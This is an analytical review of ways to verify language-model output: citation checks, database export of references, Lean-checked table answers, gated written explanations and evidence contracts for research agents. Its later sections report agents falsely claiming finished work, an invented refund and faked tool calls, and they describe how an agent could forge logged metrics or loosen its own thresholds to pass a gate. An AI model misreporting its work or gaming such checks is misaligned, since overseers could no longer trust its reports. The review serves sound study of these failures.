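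To test the labels, Naser had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 references from each group. It judged all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 with scores below 65 to be real. By that count, the lookup wrongly rejected about one in nine of the references it flagged most strongly. No person checked these verdicts, so the figure of 8 is uncertain.

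The probable group is the bigger problem because it contains 58.3% of the references Naser counts as hallucinated, even though nearly all of those sampled from it were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rate from 56.8% to 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from about 42% to about 17% across all ten models. It also changes the ranking, with GPT-5-nano dropping from second to fifth. The lower figures look much closer to the truth, but they may be too low for references produced from memory, because the total includes answers in which the model only had to choose papers from a supplied list.

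A reference can match a real paper's title and still be wrong in other fields. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and a DOI or PubMed number led to that paper. They required a title similarity of at least 0.90 and reviewed every candidate match by hand. Of the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. Most of the incorrect lists had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, about 77%, but the author list was right in 78.7% of Opus's and 28.7% of Sonnet's. Of all responses from the 26 models, only 14.9% were right in every field.

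A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is correct either. One model gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and heart disease, but with a PubMed number that belonged to a paper on orthodontics. A program that only tested whether the number worked would have accepted the reference.

### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

A search can fail to find a real reference for many reasons. The index may not cover the work, which is common for reports, court decisions and papers in languages other than English. The program may have split the reference wrongly. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) adds that the index may not yet include a recent work, or may hold the journal version of a paper that the model cited as a preprint. A failed search is also weaker evidence of fabrication when a service is down. One of Naboulsi's five sources was unavailable throughout,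 which could make real references look fabricated but could not make fabricated ones look real.

As with the hypothetical check in the first section, the share of wrong flags depends on how common false items are. If a lookup flags every fabricated reference and 2% of real ones, about four in five flags are wrong in a list of 1,000 references with 5 fabrications, but only about one in fifty are wrong if the list has 500. Its flags can therefore be quite reliable for a model's unaided output but very misleading for a bibliography that a careful person compiled.

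In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references had no match even before people used language models for writing, and the share of these stayed fairly level until late 2022. The team treated this share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server, and 1.91% on SSRN, a collection of social-science papers. Across the four collections studied, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming the trend to August continued.

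This method assumes that ordinary errors did not also become more common, but it avoids calling every missing item a fake. However, it doesn't identify which references are fake, and an editor or a writing assistant has to decide about each one.

A sensible rule for single references is to require positive evidence of invention, such as a DOI that leads to a different paper. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking manuscripts, applies a similar rule with three labels. A reference is "validated" if the indexes confirm it and "unvalidatable" if they could not be expected to, as with an unpublished manuscript. It is "suspicious" if its details contradict each other, such as a title from one paper with authors from another.

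Bibliographic lookup can also label fabricated references as real. Naboulsi checked 20 references that the lookup had labelled as real and found that 8 were fabricated. This error rate is much higher than the 1 in 32 that Zhao, Tang and Qian found, and the reason for the difference is unclear. A model judge with web search then re-examined 6,852 references labelled as real and classified 26.8% of them as fabricated.

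Adding a judge helped, but less than the first test suggested. On 50 references, the lookup and judge together agreed with Naboulsi's own labels 96% of the time, but calling every reference real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combination scored 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real. The judge also became stricter partway through the main run. The share of references it called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, although the mix of references had hardly changed, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

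### A real reference may not support the sentence

A bibliographic lookup doesn't check whether a cited source supports the claim. For example, if a model claims that a drug halves the rate of relapse and cites a real trial that measured only side effects, the reference will pass.

The experiments on fabricated references mostly did not assess whether real papers supported the passages that cited them. Topaz and colleagues left this out, as did Zhao, Tang and Qian. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the count was zero only because the judge was instructed not to assess support. In all of these studies, the share of references that are usable is therefore probably lower than the share that exist.

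Checking whether a cited work supports a claim requires the work's text. *RefVerifier* searches several open sources for the full paper and confirms that it has the right one by comparing the title on the first page with the reference, before it compares the claim with the text. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a similar tool, also downloads the cited papers and looks up the references in those papers. Many papers are behind paywalls, which is an obstacle for these tools but mostly not for a bibliographic lookup.

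### Sending the record straight to the document

A different approach is to stop the model from writing references at all. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that connects a language model to DBLP, a computer-science bibliography with more than six million entries. The user writes something informal such as "Devlin paper from 2018". The model searches DBLP, chooses a result and passes its record number to the tool, which fetches the complete entry and later writes it to a file. The model receives only the file's location, so it has no opportunity to alter an author's name or a page number. The tool changes only the short label that the document uses to refer to the entry.

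Szeider tested this with 104 vague descriptions of real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper and produce its bibliographic entry in one of three ways. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, direct export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
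| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Author list cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

In this test, access to DBLP was enough to remove the false details, even when the model wrote the entry itself. Direct export made the entries more complete, because the model often left out DOIs, volumes or page numbers when it copied a record. Direct export also guarantees that an entry contains no false details, apart from any mistakes in DBLP. This would prevent the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found, and they too recommend that a database supply the full record.

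The test was favourable in one respect, since every paper came from DBLP. In ordinary use, DBLP will lack some of the papers people want to cite, and a model might then write those references from memory. The guarantee covers a whole bibliography only if the software rejects references that did not come through the export.

The agents chose the wrong paper about one time in six, with or without direct export. Many of the descriptions fitted more than one paper, and the agents could not ask which one the user meant. Szeider expects that letting users choose between candidates would reduce these errors, but did not test this. A wrong choice is harder to notice after direct export, because the entry is complete and accurate and would pass any bibliographic lookup. To catch it, someone has to compare the paper with the sentence that cites it.

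## Answers from tables: fixed queries and machine-checked proofs

Szeider's tool keeps a bibliographic entry correct by copying it from a database, but answering a question about a table often takes more than copying. To decide which of two countries has more people, a model has to find two cells and compare them, and it can make a mistake even after finding both. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, took a table of country populations and changed Egypt's figure from about 85 million to 12, leaving Yemen's at about 25 million. Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved both figures but answered, in all three runs, that Egypt has the larger population.

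Ren designed a system, EG-VAR, to rule out such answers. The model can get facts from a table only by running queries from a fixed list, called a restricted action set. It must then supply a proof that its answer follows from the query results, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it. If no proof passes, the system abstains.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), and people now use it to verify software as well as mathematics. A user states a claim as a formula and gives a proof in small steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules.

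*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, a proof that b equals a if a equals b. The proof's only step applies the rule that an equation can be reversed. A proof that b equals c would fail because the assumptions don't mention c.

This arrangement suits language models because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. A model can make any number of guesses, and only a valid one passes. The kernel itself can have faults. In a discussion on Lean's community forum, Carneiro, Rute and Voss (2025) mentioned two bugs in its logic that came from additions to its built-in operations. For questions about tables, though, two other limits matter more.

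Lean can't read a spreadsheet, so every fact from a table has to enter the proof as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a theorem that uses an added axiom is only as sound as that axiom.

The other limitation is that the kernel can't check whether a formula means what its author intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which applies Lean to engineering theory, warns that a valid proof may establish a different statement from the intended one.

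### Four layers and one rule

EG-VAR divides the work between four layers:

- *Queries*: a Python program offers a fixed set of queries, such as looking up a cell, adding up a column or finding the row with the highest value. It runs each query and records the query, the table and the result.
- *Mappings*: a query result is a fact about cells, but the question is about countries or companies. Each table therefore has a list of mappings, which Ren calls lifts, that state what its cells mean.
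- *Kernel*: Lean checks that the answer follows from the recorded results and the mappings.
- *Solver*: the language model chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof.

The central rule is that a claim can be labelled "verified" only if its proof rests on a result that the Python program issued. The model can use these results but can't create them, so they are attested evidence in the sense of the first section. EG-VAR also has three weaker labels: supported, plausible and speculative. Its rules let a label go down but never up, so a conclusion can't rank above its weakest premise.

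The mappings need the most trust, and the country table alone has 63 of them. Ren describes them as audited, which mostly means that a model judge approved them. Claude Sonnet drafted the mappings and GPT-5.4 reviewed them. Lean then checked that they were well formed, not that they were true. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults in whole batches and did not edit any individual entry. The model review happens before any user asks a question, and anyone can inspect the result, but a wrong mapping could still certify wrong answers for as long as the table is in use.

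### From a query to a proof

One question in the test was "Which crater has the largest diameter?" EG-VAR handles it in five steps:

1. *Goal*: the formal version of the question asks for a name and a number, with verified evidence that the named crater has the largest diameter and that the number is its diameter.
2. *Query*: the model requests the row with the highest value in the "diameter (km)" column, and asks for the entry in its "name" column.
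3. *Result*: the Python program runs the query, returns "Cleopatra" and 78, and records both.
4. *Mapping*: the table's mapping states that the "name" column identifies craters. It turns a fact about a row into a claim about a crater.
5. *Proof*: the model submits "Cleopatra" as the answer, with a proof that cites the recorded result and the mapping. The kernel accepts it, and the system takes the published answer from the proof itself.

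If the model submitted any other crater, the kernel would reject the proof, because the crater in the evidence is Cleopatra. The model would then see Lean's error message and could try again, up to a fixed number of steps, after which the system abstains. The system also abstains if the table has no suitable mapping, even when the table contains the answer. Anyone who has the proof file, the mappings and Lean can repeat the check later without running the model.

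In this example, the Python program has already found the largest diameter, and the Lean proof only confirms that the model reported the result of the right query. In 88% of the test questions, the proof relies on a single piece of evidence, as it does here. A few lines of ordinary code that copied the query result into the answer would probably work as well.

Proofs are more useful when an answer combines several results. Another question is how many more executions the Spanish Inquisition's Córdoba tribunal carried out than its Valencia tribunal, counting both people and effigies. Four queries return sums of 17 and 19 for Córdoba and 2 and 0 for Valencia, and the proof must show that the answer equals (17 + 19) − (2 + 0), or 34. The goal includes all four sums, so the model can't leave one out.

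That proof uses a shortcut that runs the final calculation as compiled code. According to Lean's manual, such proofs depend on the whole compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and Lean marks them with an extra axiom. EG-VAR's list of permitted axioms doesn't include this one, so Ren's audit program, as the paper describes it, should reject the proof. The arithmetic is simple enough to prove without the shortcut, so this looks like a mistake in the example rather than a fault in the design.

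### What the two theorems guarantee

Ren states two safety theorems. In words, they are:

- *No unsupported verified outputs*: if an answer is labelled "verified" and its proof uses only permitted axioms, every observation in the proof comes from a query that the system really ran. Everything else the proof assumes belongs to EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the approved mappings for that table.
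- *No deductive errors*: every step in an accepted proof follows Lean's rules, given those axioms.

The theorem about deductive errors adds little to what Lean already does. The one about unsupported outputs adds more, but it holds only if the Python program never writes an observation without running a query. Ren argues for this by going through every place in the program that writes an axiom. This is sensible, but it is a person's reading of the code, not a machine-checked proof. The Lean library that an auditor would have to read has about 1,000 lines, while the main Python file has more than 4,400.

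Both theorems assume that the kernel, the library, the mappings and the Python program are correct. Neither covers a formal goal that misstates the question, a mapping that misreads a column, or wrong data in the table. If a typo had put Egypt's population at 12, EG-VAR would certify that Yemen has more people. The theorems therefore concern only whether the table supports the answer.

### A perfect score with prepared goals

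Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. Each question concerned a different table. The pipeline of models that wrote the mappings also selected the questions, keeping those it classified as unambiguous, and wrote a formal goal for each. The table shows how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly.

| What the model had | Correct answers out of 120 |
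|---|---|
| The table alone | 107 |
| The full set of queries | 113 |
| The queries approved for that table | 114 |
| EG-VAR: approved queries, a prepared goal and proof checking | 120 |

The model had the same queries and the same English question in the last two rows, but with EG-VAR it also had a formal goal that specified the columns, the filters and the calculation.

The six questions that separate the two rows show how much this helped. One was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The model without a goal gave a time of day, 08:36, but the prepared goal required a date, 27 November 1954. Both readings are fair, so it is odd that the question passed as unambiguous.

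Another question asked for the difference in total goals between the top-scoring forward and the top-scoring midfielder. The model without a goal answered 6 instead of the correct 7. In a later test, Sonnet wrote its own formal goal for this question but chose the column for league goals instead of total goals, and EG-VAR verified the answer 6. The prepared goal, rather than the proof checking, therefore accounted for the whole improvement on this question.

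Ren acknowledges that with prepared goals, faithfulness to the question "holds by construction", and attributes the six extra answers to what the goals specified. Ren did not run a fair comparison, which would give the other model the same specification, perhaps in plain English. The perfect score shows that EG-VAR can carry out a correct specification, but it does not show that proof checking makes answers more accurate.

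Ren describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained because the table lacked a mapping, while the model without EG-VAR answered correctly. Ren doesn't explain how this fits with the score of 120 out of 120.

### When the model writes the goal

In ordinary use, nobody prepares a formal goal for each question, so a model has to write it. Ren repeated the test on the same 120 questions with the model writing the goals, but kept the prepared mappings.

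| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Another reasonable reading of the question | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Fault in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Wrong formal goal | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstained | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Gave up | 4.2% | 0% |

The paper's headline error rates for wrong goals are 3.3% with Sonnet and 1.7% with Opus. The Opus rate is less certain than it looks because Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong goal or given up, and assumed that the two models would do equally well on the other 111.

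Sonnet with the same queries but no proofs answered 95% of these questions correctly, well above EG-VAR's 84.2%. Ren also gives EG-VAR a score of 90.0%, still lower, by counting alternative readings and benchmark faults as successes. EG-VAR didn't clearly reduce wrong answers either. Leaving aside the two benchmark faults, nine of Sonnet's verified answers (about 8%) differed from the reference, four because of wrong goals and five because of alternative readings. The model without proofs gave six wrong answers, including the time-of-day answer that was really an alternative reading. These numbers are too small to show which system is wrong more often. EG-VAR does clearly add a record that lets someone trace how each answer came about.

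The errors were ordinary misreadings:

- *Hurricanes in September*: the goal counted only entries that matched the word "September" exactly and gave 9. The prepared goal counted every entry containing the word and gave 19.
- *The top five oil and gas companies*: the goal left out "top five" and averaged the market value of all the oil and gas companies in the table.
- *Mountain peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*: the goal left out the country.

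In each case, the kernel accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. EG-VAR logs how the model interpreted ambiguous phrases, and Ren treats alternative readings as less serious than errors partly because they appear in the log. But the log also had entries for these three errors, so someone still has to judge which readings are reasonable alternatives and which are errors. For the mountain peaks, the log even listed the country as part of the goal.

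Researchers who translate mathematics into formal language have the same problem. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of a model's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the translation of a theorem about sets drops the condition that the set must not be empty. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points to two causes: models forget parts of a sentence, and many sentences have more than one formal meaning. Both causes appear in Ren's results.

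A program could have caught the error about the mountain peaks by comparing the log with the goal. Ren proposes this check but hasn't built it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a more general method, in which a model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then turns that English into a second formula. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, so a failure is a useful warning. But the method can easily miss an omission. If the first formula leaves out the country, the English version will probably leave it out too, and the two formulas will be equivalent.

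*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares the model's formula with readings that a separate linguistic analysis derives from the original sentence. This could catch an omission, but the guarantee holds only if every derived reading is legitimate. A simpler safeguard might be to show users the goal in plain words, such as "entries whose month is exactly 'September'", so that they have a chance of noticing the problem.

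### Tables that contradict what a model has learned

When a table agrees with what a model learned in training, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the table. To find out, Ren altered the table values for two sets of 20 comparison questions. In one set, the changes were extreme, such as giving Egypt 12 inhabitants. In the other, they were between 10% and 25%, enough to make Mont Blanc lower than Monte Rosa. The results table shows how many answers followed the altered values.

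| What the model had | Sonnet, extreme changes | Sonnet, small changes | Haiku, extreme changes | Haiku, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table alone | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Queries | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On Sonnet, EG-VAR followed the table 100% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for queries without proofs and 50% to 80% for the table alone. These results are more convincing than the 120 out of 120 because, when Ren repeated the set with extreme changes and Sonnet wrote its own goals, all 20 answers still followed the table.

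However, the advantage over plain queries is narrow. With queries alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, matched EG-VAR. Sonnet's errors with queries all concerned country populations or a comparison of the economies of Madrid and Berlin. Before the first set, Ren predicted errors in at least three of five subject areas even with queries, but found them in only one. Ren reports that this failed prediction led to the second set.

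Ren also tested a prompt-level guardrail in a separate trial, starting twelve questions about the population table with "According to the table below". Sonnet answered each question three times. With the approved queries, the number of answers that followed the table rose from 30 to 33 out of 36. The instruction helped with two of the questions, but Sonnet still chose Egypt over Yemen every time.

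Whether that answer was a mistake is debatable. A table that gives Egypt 12 inhabitants is obviously wrong, and most users would want to know. Silently ignoring the figure is bad, but so is certifying that Yemen has more people. The small changes make a fairer test, because a user might well have a newer or corrected figure the model has never seen.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found the same tendency in a larger test. They built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered facts, such as clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates, and asked 214 matching questions about each. The prompt told the models to use only the tables supplied. GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on both versions when it had to read a single cell. Its accuracy on the altered version was 10 percentage points lower when it had to combine tables, and 19 points lower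 when it also had to compare, count or order records. The study suggests that the problem extends well beyond a few famous countries and cities, but it doesn't test Ren's remedy, because the models had no queries to run.

### Written summaries and permitted values

EG-VAR returns a single value or name, but many companies want a readable explanation. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, studied explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program picks one to three cards to suit a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice as a list of claims. For each claim, the model writes a sentence and separately declares its type and the records, names and numbers it uses. A program then applies four checks, or gates, to these declarations:

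- *Evidence*: every declared record exists.
- *Names*: every declared card, spending category or currency is on a list of permitted names.
- *Numbers*: every declared number exactly matches an entry on a list of permitted numbers.
- *Claim type*: the claim cites the right kind of record. For example, a comparison of two cards must cite a record that names the best card in a category.

The user sees only the claims that pass all four gates. Before discarding the others, the system can send the model up to ten error messages and ask for a corrected list. It keeps whichever list has fewer failures. Gupta tested three models on 150 cases each and gave them the full records and the lists of permitted names and numbers.

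| Model | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1%, 41.3% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

Repair clearly helped only the smallest model. Llama's pass rate hardly changed and Sonnet's rose slightly, but both models had fewer passing claims per explanation after repair. A second round of repair did not clearly help Sonnet.

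After repair, 841 of Sonnet's claims still failed. All of them failed the claim-type gate, and only one also failed another gate. The original prompt never told the models which kind of record each type of claim needed, although the repair messages did. In a smaller run, 138 of the 139 claims that failed this gate had cited a real or supposed record, but of the wrong kind. The gate seems mainly to measure whether a model follows a convention about which kind of record to cite. The convention is reasonable, since most of the human raters agreed with 22 of 25 rejections. But a claim can break it and still be true, so these pass rates don't mean that nearly half of Sonnet's claims were false.

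The number gate also rejects correct statements. It treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different, a problem that Sigloch and Benzmüller avoid by storing each value in several formats. In a sample of 25 claims, the program rejected four in which all three raters had found no wrong names or numbers.

False acceptances are a more serious problem, and they can happen in two ways. First, the gates don't check the sentence itself, so a model can mention something in the text, declare nothing, and pass. The raters found one such claim. Second, the gates check names and numbers separately. Suppose the records show that card A earns $300 and card B earns $500. The sentence "Card A earns $500" contains a permitted name and a permitted number, so it would pass if it cited the right kind of record. The analyst's 23% from the first section was the same kind of error. EG-VAR is stricter here because its evidence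 ties each value to a row and a column.

Gupta concedes that a summary can pass the check "while remaining semantically misleading", but presents this as a risk from a model that has access to the permitted values and exploits them. In the example with the two cards, an ordinary mix-up is enough to produce a misleading summary. Gupta's advice not to present a "verified" label as a guarantee of accuracy is sound and applies equally to EG-VAR.

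The gates check a typical explanation of 14 claims in about 9 millionths of a second, while generating and repairing one with Sonnet costs about five cents. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to permit and which records each type of claim needs, and this has to be done again for every new subject. EG-VAR's mappings take similar effort. Ren argues that each table needs them only once, however many questions people ask about it, but the main test asked only one question per table, so it couldn't show this saving.

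An obvious alternative is a fixed template that a program fills in from the records. Like Szeider's direct export, it would prevent the model from changing any values. It would also keep each number with the right card. Gupta acknowledges that the study did not compare the system with a template. After repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims, and a template would be an improvement for those users, even though templates tend to read stiffly and can't answer unexpected questions.

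## Claims by research agents that a task is finished

A program can check a model's answer about a table against the table itself, which already exists. Checking an agent's claim that it has trained a model or reviewed a folder of files requires a record of what the agent did, but users often see only the agent's closing message.

Research agents' claims that a task is finished are often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. A program read the log of tool calls and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A model judge then compared the final reports with the program's counts. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed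 a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, although the prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also did worse work, missing 58.2% of the defects the team had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Training has not solved the problem. OpenAI reported reducing such claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but three GPT-5.6 models released later gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates may well be lower in easier work.

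*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and also found false claims of success. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that the database did not contain. When agents failed at a task, they claimed success 45% of the time in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks independent checking may explain the difference, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, so the comparison can't establish that.

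Asking another model to read the conversation did little to detect false claims of success. Advani tried five model judges with several prompts, and even gave them the correct task specification. Given a false claim and a true one, the judges rated the false one as more suspect at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled them. This is a good reason to check the state of the system instead of the agent's account of it.

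### An evidence contract and two gates

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, applies this idea to agents that run machine-learning experiments. A claim that a task is finished reaches the final report only if a database contains evidence that the agents specified beforehand. The database is MLflow, open-source software for tracking experiments, which gives each run of a program an identifier and stores the numbers and files the program sends.

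Before any code runs, the agents write an evidence contract, which lists what must exist if the task succeeds. In Chen's example, the task is to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The contract requires:

- *A run identifier*: the code under which MLflow stores the run.
- *A status*: MLflow must list the run as "FINISHED".
- *Files*: the trained model, a file of metrics and a training log.
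- *Metrics*: a validation loss (a measure of error) between 0 and 5, and at least one full pass through the training data.

The approval gate is a pre-action check on this contract. It rejects a contract that lacks a required field, lists no files, gives a metric without a type and range, or has a placeholder such as "TBD" in place of the run identifier. Three model agents must then all approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7. This part of the gate is a model judge, but it isn't independent because the same agents also write the code.

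After the code has run, the verification gate makes up to four checks in MLflow:

1. The run identifier leads to a run.
2. The run's status is "FINISHED".
3. Every required file is among the run's records.
4. If the contract specifies required metrics, MLflow has a value for each one within the agreed range.

A task that fails at either gate can go back for correction up to twice at each stage. The checks in MLflow are deterministic, unlike the three agents' approval.

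### What a passed gate establishes

An agent can't produce a valid run identifier without logging something to MLflow, so Chen calls the evidence tamper-resistant. But the agent writes the program that does the logging, and that program could send MLflow an accuracy of 94.3% without training anything and save an empty file under the trained model's name. The record would show only that MLflow had received them. The published algorithm also doesn't check when the run took place or which code it used, so an old run with the right file names could pass.

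Forged records are a realistic concern. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

The metric check is also weaker than Chen's introduction suggests. The introduction gives the example of an agent that reports 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file shows 76.2%. The gate compares the logged value with the contract's range but not with the number in the agent's report, so this false claim would pass under any contract whose range includes 76.2%.

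The published rules are also inconsistent. The example contract has a field called "metrics", but the algorithm looks for "required_metrics" and skips the check if that field is missing. If the software follows the algorithm literally, it will not check the metrics in Chen's example.

Even an accurate record of a finished run covers only some of a research agent's claims. *Scientist One*, which presents another research system, reports that papers by such agents routinely give scores on the wrong scale and describe methods that don't match the code. A query about status and files can't find these faults, but a verifier that searches the agent's full record of actions might.

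### Three versions on eight tasks

Chen tested three versions of the system on eight tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. One version had only prompts that told the agents to reflect on and criticise their own work. Another had the verification gate but no approval gate, and the third had both.

| | Self-critique prompts | Verification gate only | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had to log evidence in MLflow | No | Yes | Yes |
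| Agents could retry after a failure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks verified | 0 of 8 | 5 or 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| False claims, as reported | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Total time | 24 minutes | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |

Chen concludes that both gates are necessary. Using them takes about 8.3% more time than prompting alone. Chen also argues that trustworthy results depend on the system's architecture rather than the size of the model, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't compare the effects of architecture and size.

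The 25% figure does not fit Chen's definition of a false claim, which is a task that the system marks as verified although its evidence fails. With verification alone, both tasks behind the 25% failed at the gate, and the paper describes the gate as "correctly blocking the claim" in each case. No false claim got through, so the rate should be 0%. Another table lists the same two tasks as wasted executions, which the 25% appears to measure.

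The 0% for both gates is also unsurprising, because Chen evaluates each claim by repeating the gate's own queries about the run's status, files and metrics. Any claim that passed the gate will also pass this evaluation, unless the records change in between. A more informative test would have people examine the trained models and files to see whether the agents had done the work.

### What the approval gate changed

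Adding the approval gate changed the outcome of three tasks.

- *T06, training CLIP*: the contract called for eight metrics, but with verification alone the code logged only five, so the task failed. With both gates, the agents noticed before the run that the code did not produce three of the metrics, and removed them from the contract. The task then passed with five.
- *T09, a pipeline with several steps*: the contract contained a placeholder instead of a run identifier. With verification alone, the agent ran the whole pipeline, forgot to log its files and failed. The approval gate rejected the placeholder, the agent corrected the contract, and the task passed.
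- *T13, exporting a chart*: this task passed with verification alone. The approval gate blocked it because the contract contained placeholders.

T09 is the best evidence for the approval gate, because an early check that took very few resources prevented a wasted run. T06 is less convincing because logging five metrics counted as failure in one version and success in the other, so the improvement came from requiring less evidence. Requiring less may have been sensible if the other three metrics didn't matter, but the paper does not discuss whether they did.

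Chen counts T13 as a success for the approval gate. A user who wanted the chart would probably see it as a false rejection, since the system could do the task. The contract for T09 also had a placeholder, which the agent fixed on a retry. Chen does not explain why this did not happen with T13.

### Why the prompt-only result is hard to interpret

The version with prompts alone claimed success on all eight tasks and had verifiable evidence for none. But its agents did not have to log anything in MLflow, where Chen looked for the evidence. The agents may have trained the models and produced the charts without recording them there. The 100% figure therefore shows that the agents did not log evidence when logging was optional, and the number of false claims among the eight is unknown.

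A fairer comparison would give the prompt-only agents the same contract, logging instructions and chance to retry. The experimenter could then run the verification gate without enforcing its verdict. This would show how often agents make false claims when they know what evidence they need, which would help a developer decide whether to add a gate.

The paper also contradicts itself about what happened. For verification alone, one table gives five verified tasks and another gives six. The text mentions a task that stopped with a runtime error, which would explain the lower number, but the task-by-task table has no such failure. The tasks themselves change from one part of the paper to another:

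| Task | In the design | In the results | In the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| T01 | Set up an access token and download a model | Hugging Face setup | Extract attention data from CLIP |
| T03 | Load part of Flickr8k, a set of photographs | Train on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | Recover from an import error |
| T04 | Train CLIP on part of a dataset | Generate synthetic data | Validate a data path |
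| T09 | Run an end-to-end pipeline | ReAct agent | Check for evidence in MLflow |

This doesn't show which jobs the agents did. For T01, the appendix gives a typical count of 120 files with both gates and a minimum of five with verification alone, so the versions may not have done the same job.

Each version attempted each task once. Chen argues that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. MLflow will return the same result each time, but the agent may behave differently on another attempt. In T09 it didn't log its files, but it might have logged them if it had run again.

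The time figures are uncertain for the same reason. The version with both gates also never ran T13. If that task had taken three minutes, the average for the prompt-only version, the extra time would have been about 21% instead of 8.3%. In a chart in the paper, approval, verification and retries account for 55% of the time with both gates, or about 14 minutes, but the total was only two minutes longer than with prompts alone. Both figures can be right only if the tasks ran much faster with the gates, so the 8.3% doesn't measure how much time the gates add.

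The basic argument for the verification gate rests on how the gate works, not on these numbers. The gate rejects any report that lacks a finished run with named files, whereas a system that relies on the agent's word will accept a false report. The experiment doesn't show how many false reports a well-instructed agent would make, or how many of them would come with records good enough to pass.

### Agreeing on the evidence before work starts

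The idea of an evidence contract also survives, as T09 illustrates. A program can check for a file only if someone has named it. An agent that names the file after finishing the work can choose whatever evidence it happens to have. Anthropic, which develops Claude, similarly reports that when its engineers built long-running coding agents, they had to develop grading criteria before they could get reliable grades from a separate evaluator.

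*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a stricter contract for software written by agents. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could refute, and the technique and threshold for testing each one. For example, the requirement that users can read only their own documents leads to the claim that the system returns no document without authentication. An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before any code exists, so the agent that builds the software can't adjust the claims to suit its results. The contract lists any ambiguity in the specification as an open question for the person to see.

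EviBound's contract is much less firm, because the agents write it, approve it and can revise it after the run. When a metric falls outside its range, the system sends the task back for "contract refinement", on the assumption that the criteria were too strict or wrongly specified. If the CLIP model's validation loss were 7, above the limit of 5, the agents could raise the limit to 8 and the task would pass. Sometimes a limit is wrong, but a person should approve the change, or at least see it in the report.

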